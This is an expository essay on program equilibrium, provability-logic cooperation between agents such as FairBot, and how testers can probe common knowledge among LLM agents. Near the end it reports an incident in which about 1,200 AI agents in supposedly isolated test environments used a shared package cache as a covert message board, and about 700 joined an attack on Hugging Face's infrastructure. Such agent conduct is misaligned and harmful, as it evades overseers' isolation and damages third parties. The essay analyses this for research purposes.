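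Suppose two programs, A and B, each follow the rule "I cooperate if you do". If each applies the rule by running the other's code, A will run B, which will run A again, and so on, so neither will ever reach a decision.

### Comparing the texts

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) avoids the regress because a program is also a file, which another program can read. Each player submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If both submit it, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

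The check is finite because it only compares two files character by character. Neither program has to predict what the other will do, which avoids the regress. The method extends to other games and to more players: each program carries out an agreed plan if all the texts match, and punishes any player whose text differs. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to punish it.

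However, the comparison is too strict. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the comparison fails if one program contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The programs then defect against each other even though they follow the same rule.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, return to programs that run their opponents' code, which are more robust because they respond the same way to any two programs that act alike. Such programs can avoid simulating each other forever by stopping at random. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.01, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, the simulations continue until one program cooperates outright, and every program above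 it copies that action, so both cooperate. This takes 100 levels on average. The chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, but no fixed number is always enough.

### Searching for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers. The notation □p means "PA proves p".

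If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect both of their proof searches to fail, because each seems to depend on the other succeeding first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and reports that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

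The answer depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

if PA proves "□p implies p", then PA proves p.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves p, then p is true" only when it can prove p. This is surprising because PA seems like it should be able to prove that statement for every p.

Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

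1. □A implies B. (This is FairBot 2's rule.)
2. □B implies A. (This is FairBot 1's rule.)
3. □(A and B) implies □A and □B. (A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.)
4. □(A and B) implies (A and B). (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. A and B. (From 4, by Löb's theorem.)

So there is a proof for each FairBot to find, and both cooperate. The argument depends only on the rules the programs follow, so they can be written in different languages.

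Löb's theorem itself has a short proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out. It uses three facts about PA. If PA proves p, it also proves □p. PA proves that □(p implies q) and □p together imply □q. And PA proves that □p implies □□p. The proof also needs a sentence s that PA can show to be equivalent to "□s implies p". Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets arithmetical sentences refer to themselves, supplies one. Now assume that PA proves "□p implies p":

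1. □s implies □(□s implies p). (From the definition of s.)
2. □s implies (□□s implies □p). (From 1.)
3. □s implies □□s. (The third fact.)
4. □s implies □p. (From 2 and 3.)
5. □s implies p. (From 4 and the assumption.)
6. s. (Line 5 is equivalent to s.)
7. □s. (PA has just proved s.)
8. p. (From 5 and 7.)

Once PA proves that both FairBots cooperate, it can also prove that this is provable, that its provability is provable, and so on. Any agent that reasons in PA can then derive each level of mutual expectation, as it can when an induction proof establishes common knowledge. But the induction rule has to start from an event that has already occurred, such as the commander's announcement, while the FairBots need only their two conditional rules.

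Provability differs from knowledge here. If each general attacks exactly when he knows that the other will, the rule allows them to always attack or never attack, just as the equation for common knowledge has several solutions. The corresponding equation for provability, "p if and only if □p", has only one solution up to provable equivalence, and in it p is true. Löb's theorem could not hold for knowledge, because "if A knows p, then p is true" holds for every p, and the theorem would then make every p provable.

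### Working out a match on a chain of worlds

When FairBot's opponent defects, there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, so a program that searches all proofs for one never finishes. Arbital's *Modal combat* therefore gives the agents an oracle for the halting problem. But for many agents, a short calculation gives the result without a search.

Barasz and colleagues call an agent modal if its action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and certain simpler agents. FairBot is modal, but Tennenholtz's program is not, because it treats two programs differently even when they provably always act alike.

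To work out the result of a match between modal agents, we use a Kripke model with worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The worlds are a device for calculating with □, which here means "true in all lower-numbered worlds". They don't represent situations that the agents consider possible. World 0 has no worlds below it, so □p is true there for every p, and even □⊥ is true, though ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

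In FairBot's match against itself, let p be "FairBot cooperates", so that p is true in exactly the worlds where □p is true. In world 0, □p is true, so p is true. In world 1, □p is true because p is true in world 0, so p is true again, and the same reasoning applies to every later world.

DefectBot always defects, so "DefectBot cooperates" is a contradiction, and FairBot cooperates with it exactly where □⊥ is true. □⊥ is true in world 0. It is false from world 1 onwards because ⊥ is false in world 0, so FairBot defects in all of those worlds.

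The value the row settles on is the actual outcome. World 0 represents the case where PA proves a contradiction, and the next few worlds represent similar failures. Assuming that PA proves only truths, none of these failures occurs. PA alone can prove any outcome that holds in every world. It cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that is false in world 0, but PA+1 can prove it by adding the axiom that PA is consistent.

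As we move up the chain, a □-formula can change from true to false but never back, because □p is false in every world above one where p is false. If all the □-formulas have the same values in two consecutive worlds, nothing changes after that. So if a match involves n different □-formulas, every row settles by world n, and we can stop there. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes this method, and Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results.

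The calculation also shows how much the outcome depends on the exact wording of an agent's rule. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although it would do better by defecting. PrudentBot is designed to fix this by cooperating only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. On the chain, a proof in PA+1 requires a statement to be true in all lower worlds except world 0.

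The table gives the first agent's action in each world, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The "PA-only PrudentBot" uses PA for both proofs. The "trusting agent" cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against it.

| First agent | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
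| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PA-only PrudentBot | PA-only PrudentBot | C | D | D | D |
| Trusting agent | Trusting agent | D | D | D | D |
| Trusting agent | FairBot | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot | Trusting agent | C | D | D | D |

PrudentBot cooperates with itself, but the version that uses only PA does not. In world 0, each copy would cooperate even with DefectBot, so PA alone cannot prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot.

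The trusting agent sounds more generous than FairBot but does worse. Two trusting agents defect against each other, because "both defect" satisfies the same equation for them that "both cooperate" satisfies for FairBot. When a trusting agent plays FairBot, the trusting agent cooperates and FairBot defects.

No modal agent can look arbitrarily far up the chain. Barasz and colleagues describe an agent, WaitFairBot, that defects in worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does. After that it is willing to cooperate, but only with an opponent that cooperates with it in every world from K onwards. Suppose another modal agent defects against DefectBot. WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot through world K, so if K is large enough, the other agent will have settled on defection by then, and the two will never reach mutual cooperation. As with the line of states, any fixed depth is too small for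 some case, but the depth needed for a particular match can be worked out from its □-formulas.

### An endless queue of agents

The logic of □ used here, called GL after Gödel and Löb, is not compact. To see this, imagine an endless queue in which each agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the next one does. Let x_0 be "agent 0 cooperates", x_1 be "agent 1 cooperates", and so on. The rules are

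x_0 if and only if □x_1, x_1 if and only if □x_2, and so on,

and we assume that these rules hold in every world.

All the rules together imply x_0, but no finite subset of them does. If x_0 were false in some world, x_1 would be false in a lower world, x_2 in a still lower one, and so on forever. This is impossible because no numbering of worlds can go down forever, and GL's models in general exclude such endless sequences. With only the rules for agents 0 to N, however, agent N + 1 may defect, and the lack of a proof can then spread back to agent 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a set of formulas for which compactness fails for the same reason.

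This causes no problem when two modal agents meet, because their match involves only finitely many formulas. We can combine these into a single question, which a finite calculation can answer because GL is weakly complete and decidable. Deciding GL in general is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding the logic of K for several agents, but a match between modal agents requires only the chain.

Even the endless queue has a finite proof if one program, with the agent's number as a parameter, generates every agent's code. This common rule replaces infinitely many separate premises, as it did for the agreement that had to hold in every round. PA can then express "every agent in the queue cooperates" as a single sentence, Q. If PA proves Q, then for each agent it proves that the next one cooperates, so each agent cooperates. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "□Q implies Q", and by Löb's theorem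 it proves Q.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search every proof. Critch therefore studies FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of up to k characters. Löb's theorem does not directly apply to it, since a proof may exist but be too long for it to find.

Let □_n p mean that p has a proof of at most n characters. Critch proves a bounded version of the theorem for a formal system that can express proofs about programs and write numbers in binary. Suppose the system proves, for every k,

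□_f(k) p(k) implies p(k),

where f(k) is the length limit for a given k. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.

What counts as fast enough depends on two costs. Any proof about a particular k has to write k down, which takes about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. The number 10^100, for example, has 333 binary digits. The argument must also prove, inside the system, that certain proofs exist. Let 𝓔(n) be a bound on the length needed to do this for a proof of n characters. Critch requires

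f(k) ≻ 𝓔(O(lg k)),

which means that f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of 𝓔(c lg k), for every constant c. He expects 𝓔(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed theorem prover, so f(k) only has to outgrow lg k. For FairBot_k, f(k) is k itself, which easily meets the condition. So when k is large enough, two copies of FairBot_k find short proofs and cooperate.

The theorem also covers agents with different code and different search limits, provided each agent allows extra proof length for longer opponents. If 𝓔 is proportional to n, allowing more than 6L^2 extra characters of proof for an opponent with L characters of code is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, that is more than six million characters.

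Critch gives no numerical value for the threshold, so an engineer who sets k to a million cannot tell from the theorem whether two copies will cooperate. If k is too small, both defect, even though neither is designed to exploit the other. Running the programs would settle the question in principle, but the search may be too long to finish, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^2,000 strings of 1,000 characters.

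### Having the right code

FairBot proves a statement about what its opponent's program does when given FairBot's code. The proof predicts the opponent's action only if the opponent runs that program and receives that code. If A sends B the code for FairBot but runs DefectBot instead, B may prove that FairBot would cooperate, and so cooperate and get 0. Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup.

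Sending code over an unreliable channel brings back the generals' problem. If A doesn't know whether its code reached B, it doesn't know which input B's program received. The usual version of the game avoids this by making the exchange one of its rules, and therefore common knowledge before the programs start. In Tennenholtz's setup, a shared computer receives and runs all the programs. Such a host could make the programs common knowledge, as the commander did with the plan by reading it aloud to both generals, if everyone can rely on it to run exactly the files it shows them.

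The agents also need to trust the proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which restates the FairBot argument, explicitly assumes that the formal system is sound, since proving that another agent will cooperate offers no protection if the theorem is false. Even an exact copy of a learned agent's code may not reveal what the agent will do.

### Predicting each other in endless games

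A designer can predict every match and still not know which program to submit. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a game in which one player must win and the other must lose. Each modal agent's action eventually stops changing along the chain, so for any finite set of modal agents, some other modal agent defeats them all. The designers therefore have no equilibrium, even if they pick their agents at random.

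Reflective oracles let the agents themselves act at random. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. For programs that output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" if the probability of 1 is above p, and "no" if the probability of 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

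A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such oracles for agents that learn about each other over an endless game. Each agent starts with a probability distribution over the programs the other might be running. An agent's best response to its distribution may be more complex than any program in it, so the other agent may have assigned that response zero probability. If the distributions instead cover programs that can consult a reflective oracle, the best responses can be programs of the same kind.

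*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls a function f limit computable if some algorithm, given an input x and a stage k, returns answers that approach f(x) as k increases. We can stop at any stage and have a preliminary answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for programs with any finite set of possible outputs.

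Limit computability is much weaker than a finite check. Even the halting problem is limit computable. At stage k, a procedure can run the machine for k steps and answer "it halts" if the machine has halted, and "it never halts" otherwise. This answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. But if the machine never halts, no stage shows that the current answer is final.

The 2025 construction builds the oracle from finite approximations. As long as each approximation extends the one before, the answer probabilities change by less than 2^−k after stage k, or less than 1/1,024 after stage 10. That would be a usable error bound if the algorithm could always tell that its current approximation belonged to an endless series of extensions.

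No algorithm can provide such a guarantee for every question, because it could then compute the oracle to any desired accuracy, which is impossible. Suppose a program used the algorithm to estimate how likely the oracle is to answer yes when asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The program outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and outputs 1 otherwise. Because the program always gives the same output, the oracle must answer correctly with certainty. An estimate accurate to within 1/4 would therefore be above 1/2 if the program outputs 1, but the program outputs 1 only when the estimate is 1/2 or below. The same contradiction arises if it outputs 0.

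We could calculate in advance that 688 steps were enough for a discounted total, and we can use the number of □-formulas to work out where to stop in a match between modal agents. In general, we can't calculate a stopping point in advance for a reflective oracle. An auditor who asks at stage one million whether A will cooperate with probability above 0.9 may get the final answer, but she can't tell whether it is final. Real agents would also have to act on preliminary answers, so a theorem about agents with the finished oracle would not automatically apply to them.

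## What can tests of running AI systems show?

An auditor who has neither the agents' code nor a description of the system can only watch what the agents do. A program can automate this by collecting traces of the running system and checking them against a specification. Such monitoring can show that common knowledge is missing, but not that it is present.

### What observed runs can refute

A run and a second one that agent A cannot distinguish from it, on which some property φ fails, are enough to refute the claim that A knows φ of the first run. Refuting mutual knowledge to depth k takes a chain of at most k + 1 runs. For common knowledge, there is no upper limit on how long the chain may need to be.

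*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that looks for such chains. The monitor stores every run it has seen. To check whether φ is common knowledge on one of them, it builds the set of runs that chains reach from that run, much as HySO does from below, but uses only the stored runs. If φ fails on any run in this set, the monitor reports a violation.

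That verdict is final because new runs can enlarge the set but cannot remove the run on which φ fails. A clean result could still be overturned, since the next run might supply a missing link. To confirm common knowledge, the auditor would have to know that she had seen every run the system can produce, which would require a description of the system.

For some claims, new runs can change the verdict from true to false and back again. One example is the claim that φ is common knowledge on at least one run. If φ holds on the first run, the claim is true of the runs seen so far. If φ fails on a second run that some agent cannot tell from the first, the claim becomes false. A third run on which φ holds, and which every agent can tell from the first two, makes it true again. Beutner and colleagues show that no algorithm can determine, for every specification in their logic, whether a final verdict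 always remains possible. Their monitor gives a final answer only when the form of the specification guarantees that later runs cannot change it.

The problem is simpler if the number of runs is fixed, as when b copies of a system run side by side and the monitor receives one more step of each at every tick. Any set of these runs has at most b members, so b variables for individual runs can replace a variable for a set. The specification then compares individual runs, and existing tools for HyperLTL can monitor it. With three runs, for example, no chain needs more than two steps, so mutual knowledge to depth 2 is common knowledge. But this assumes that the agents consider only those three runs possible, and real agents usually cannot rule out many runs that never happened.

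### A chain the tester has to see

Beutner and colleagues illustrate the monitor with a variant of van der Meyden's delayed-message example. At each step, the sender is still trying to send the message (s), the message is delayed (d), or the receiver has it (r). A delay lasts one step. Agent 1, the sender, sees only whether the current state is s, and Agent 2, the receiver, sees only whether it is r.

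Let sr^n be the run with one s followed by n r's, in which the message arrives as early as possible. A chain leads from it to a run in which the message has not arrived:

sr^n – sdr^(n−1) – s^2r^(n−1) – s^2dr^(n−2) – … – s^nr – s^nd

For n = 3 the chain has six runs, shown here with a dash wherever an agent cannot identify the state:

| Run | Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Has the message arrived? |
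|---|---|---|---|
| s r r r | s – – – | – r r r | yes |
| s d r r | s – – – | – – r r | yes |
| s s r r | s s – – | – – r r | yes |
| s s d r | s s – – | – – – r | yes |
| s s s r | s s s – | – – – r | yes |
| s s s d | s s s – | – – – – | no |

Agent 1 cannot tell srrr from sdrr, agent 2 cannot tell sdrr from ssrr, and so on down the table. So the message's arrival is not common knowledge on srrr, although it is mutual knowledge to depth 4.

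To refute the claim about srrr, the monitor must see all six runs. Seeing sssd, where the message has not arrived, is not enough, because neither agent would confuse it with srrr. If the monitor has seen every run except ssdr, its set for srrr stops at ssrr, and the message has arrived in all three runs in that set. If ssdr occurs once in 10,000 runs, the tester should expect to wait about 10,000 runs to see it.

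The tool MoSo, which implements the monitor, found the violation in every test of this example. It took an average of half a second for 35 runs of 20 steps and almost four minutes for 155 runs of 80 steps.

Beutner and colleagues also used MoSo on random runs of the muddy children puzzle. With about half as many rounds as children, which is too few for common knowledge, MoSo found a violation within 0.4 seconds for up to nine children, while full model checking had reached only four. The next table gives the average number of runs it needed, with a dash where there is no violation to find:

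| Rounds | 2 children | 3 children | 4 children | 5 children | 6 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | – | 15.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 3 | – | – | 31.0 | 33.1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 63.0 | 43.3 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 127.0 |

Violations are hardest to find when the children are one round short of common knowledge. In that case, the number of runs needed to find one roughly doubles with each extra child. With six children, common knowledge still fails at five rounds and holds at six, but a tester who stopped after 100 runs might see no difference between the two.

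### Testing one level at a time

A tester can also ask the agents directly whether A knows p, whether A knows that B knows p, and so on. If the agents answer correctly on the run srrr, they pass every question up to depth 4. At depth 5 one statement fails: agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows that the message has arrived. On the run srrrr, which is one step longer, they would pass up to depth 6. As on the line of states, passing every test up to depth k does not show whether the agents would pass at depth k + 1.

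The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the group. If the agents are introspective, the tester can skip immediate repetitions such as "A knows that A knows". That leaves n(n − 1)^(k−1) questions at depth k for n agents. For two agents, this is only two questions at each depth, but for five agents it is 1,280 at depth 5 and about 1.3 million at depth 10.

Questioning a system can also change its answer. If a tester asks A whether B knows about the plan, A learns that B may have heard of it. The tester can avoid this by questioning a copy of A and then deleting the copy, but she learns only what the copy answers, which may differ from what A would act on.

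### What a language model can know

Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge applies to language models without any assumption about what happens inside them. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens in its context. If an agent has the same context in two situations, and the same contents in any memory it can consult, it behaves the same way in both, apart from chance. Under the definition, the agent knows p if p is true in every situation that would give it that context and memory.

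On this definition, what an agent writes about its knowledge does not settle what it knows. An agent may correctly write "B has read the plan", but it does not know this if it could have received the same input when B had not read the plan. An agent may know something that it never uses or mentions. The modeller has to decide which situations are possible. If an agent would receive the same input whether its partner was a copy of itself or a different model, it does not know that its partner is a copy, even when that is true.

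No tester can try every input, even if the context is much shorter than the 100,000 tokens in the earlier example. With the same vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens still allows 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 inputs. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^1,000 inputs would remain. A tester who had tried a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 10^26.

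These numbers are finite, but an agent that can also write to files or a database of unlimited size has no upper limit on its number of possible states.

Testers therefore sample, and they usually measure whether agents succeed together. Agents can succeed because each expects the other's action and expects the other to expect its own. They can also succeed because they share a habit, because one adapts to the other, or because information passes between them without either noticing its source. Experiments from 2026 contain examples of each.

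### Agreement through shared habits

People who cannot communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, models had to simply choose an option ("pick"), guess what another participant would choose ("guess"), or try to make the same choice as an unseen partner ("coordinate"). The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score about 1.

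The main analysis covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. They beat the human participants under "pick", but their lead narrowed under "guess" and "coordinate". On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better than the models.

The models' largest advantage was thus in the condition where they were not asked to think about a partner. High agreement there shows that they have similar preferences, not that they expect anything of one another. A rise in agreement once the players know they have to match would be better evidence of expectation. In Amsterdam, people agreed more often in the "coordinate" condition and chose a different kind of option.

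Aharon and colleagues found that raising the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B did not help. At the higher level, the model often wrote long justifications and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list. The experimenters had shuffled the lists, so this rule fails whenever a partner sees a different order. Models from the same family agreed more often because their answers varied less. A prompt that asked for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' scores to human level or above, without asking them to reason about a partner's beliefs.

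In a bargaining game, two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player, and both are penalized for each disk they disagree on. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with choices students had made in an earlier experiment. The model did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. That program has no model of its partner, so a good score in this game is weak evidence that GPT-oss-120B has one.

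### When reasoning depths fit

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a chosen depth of reasoning into each agent. They call an agent order 0 if it treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and responds accordingly, and an order-2 agent does the same for an order-1 partner. All the agents run on the language model Llama-3.3-70B.

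In one game, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points in a round if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum is 75. The agents see only their partner's last choice, and they start from a round in which both chose the same option. The depth of reasoning determines what each does next:

| Order | How it expects its partner to act | What it does |
|---|---|---|
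| 0 | as it did last time | switches |
| 1 | its partner will switch | stays |
| 2 | its partner will stay | switches |

Two order-0 agents switch in every round and score 0. Two order-1 agents stay and also score 0. An order-0 agent paired with an order-2 agent scores 0 as well. When one agent's order is exactly one above the other's, one switches and the other stays, and they score 75 in all 30 repetitions. Mu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two navigation games and a cooking game.

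A perfect score in the matrix game therefore doesn't require mutual expectation. In the pair with orders 0 and 1, only the order-1 agent predicts its partner. In the pair with orders 1 and 2, the order-1 agent takes its partner for an order-0 agent, so it correctly predicts what its partner will do but is wrong about why. The same was true of the two people in Lewis's example who each took the other for an automaton. Adding a level of reasoning doesn't bring the agents closer to common knowledge. It changes an agent's choice from "switch" to "stay" or the reverse, and whether this helps depends on the partner.

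Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that counts how often each of the three orders has mispredicted its partner. One version always relies on the order with the fewest errors. It scored 75 against partners of order 0 and order 2, although it could not tell them apart because they act alike in this game. Against order 1 it scored 70. But two copies of this agent scored 0 together, because they revised their estimates in the same way at the same time. Another version picks an order at random, with lower weights for those that have made more errors. Two copies of it averaged 68.17, because the random choices broke the symmetry between them.

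Scores become even harder to interpret when there are more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two and more randomness in the model's output, an order-2 agent averaged 66 points with an order-0 partner, even though their orders do not fit. An order-1 agent and an order-2 partner, whose orders do fit, averaged 46.5. A tester who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the first pair understood each other better.

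### Success through a shared store

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) removed all mention of other agents. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a key-value store, which the prompt described as a place to save intermediate work. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one case, agent 0 could work out that a number C_B was 34, agent 2 could work out that a number C_A was 39, and both had to report the product. Neither had the information to calculate the other's number.

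Both agents looked in the store and found it empty. Each saved its own half under the name its task used. They looked again, found the half they needed, and submitted 1,326. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 trials. In a second implementation, which another researcher built from a written protocol, they did so in 47 of 50.

When each agent had a private store instead, with the same prompts and commands, joint success fell to 0 of 50 in both implementations. The shared store therefore carried the information that made success possible. Without the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of trials in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both implementations. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not look again after their partner had written to it.

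Abrahamsson and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse when looking only at a success rate: that an agent read another's entry, that the entry changed what the reader did, and that an agent wrote the entry so that another would read it. They establish the first two, but the evidence is against the third. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their half in all 50 trials whether the store was shared or private. Without the instruction to check again, they saved it in 28 and 23 trials with a shared store and in 27 and 20 with a private one.

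Halpern and Moses's definition leads to the same conclusion. When an agent saved its half, it received the same input as it would have with a private store, so it did not know that anyone else could see the entry. Entries did not name their author, and an agent could not tell whether another had read them. At the end, both agents had the right answer, but neither knew that the other had it. This did no harm because, unlike a general who attacks alone, an agent that submitted the right answer lost nothing if its partner failed.

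The agents' written reasoning also contains little about partners. Of 381 agents that had half of a joint problem and read another agent's entry, 21 referred to another worker, agent or process, and 20 of those did so before they had seen any entry from another agent. None of the 21 were GPT-6 Astra agents, which made up 100 of the 381. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between shared and private stores, because an agent may take something into account without writing it down.

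Counts of reading can include accidents. In one set of 50 trials, GPT-5 nano's agents appeared to read each other's entries in 17 trials. Most of these reads were accidental because two agents had chosen the same name, such as "calc", and one read back a value that the other had overwritten. The count fell from 17 to 2 when it included only reads of names that the reader had not used itself.

Sample size also matters. When an event occurs in 50 of 50 trials, the 95 per cent interval that Abrahamsson and colleagues report has a lower bound of 0.93. At that rate per round, the chance of 100 successes in a row is below one in a thousand. To show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million rounds, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure, under the conditions in which the agents will work. Even then, she would have only her own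 estimate of the agents' reliability, while common p-belief requires probabilities that the agents themselves assign.

Changing one agent can also invalidate the results. In each trial, all four agents ran the same model. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Hayler and colleagues, in which leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Tests on copies are therefore weak evidence about a group that will include other developers' agents, or about the same group after one member is updated.

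The experiment was prompted by an incident in July 2026 in which, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated test environments used a shared package cache as a message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Organising through messages is better evidence of expectations than finding a saved number, because posting a message for others makes sense only if someone might read it. A reply also shows that someone did read it. Each exchange still supports only a few levels, and the author of the last message may not know whether anyone read it.

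### Testing for beliefs about beliefs

*Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper by Song and colleagues in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), proposes a direct test. Several language-model agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key, and must unlock a door at the same moment. Every agent can see a transcript of all their messages. The group counts as having approximate common knowledge of the colour when the agents' beliefs about the colour and about one another's beliefs agree, they have acknowledged this to each other in messages such as "I know that you know", and no agent has changed any of these beliefs for three turns.

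Song and colleagues plan to compare free conversation with two kinds of prompt. One asks each agent to state its own belief about the colour. The other also asks it to state what the others believe and to acknowledge what they know. With this more detailed prompt, they expect the agents' beliefs to agree at least 90 per cent of the time, but the paper contains no data.

The criteria stop at beliefs about beliefs, so a group could meet them and still lack beliefs at the next level. Another problem is that the detailed prompt tells the agents to write acknowledgments, which the experiment then counts as evidence. An agent that only follows the instruction would produce the same messages as one that keeps track of what the others know.

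The transcript may contribute more to common knowledge than the acknowledgments do. If every agent always receives the whole transcript before acting, then once all of them have received a message, it is common knowledge that the message is there, whatever they write about it. The message could still be wrong about the key's colour. The argument fails if the transcript grows too long for an agent's context and the system drops the oldest messages.

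To find out whether agents act on expectations, a tester can hold the task fixed and vary only what an agent can know about the others. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that this kind of design is necessary to show whether agents ever write for others to read. In half the trials of their experiment, the prompt could truthfully state that another agent can read the store, and in the other half that nobody else can. If agents saved their results more often when told that another agent can read the store, this would be evidence that they take a reader into account. To test the next level, the tester would vary whether the reader knows that the writer has this information. Every further level needs its own comparison, because an agent that responds to two levels may still ignore the third.
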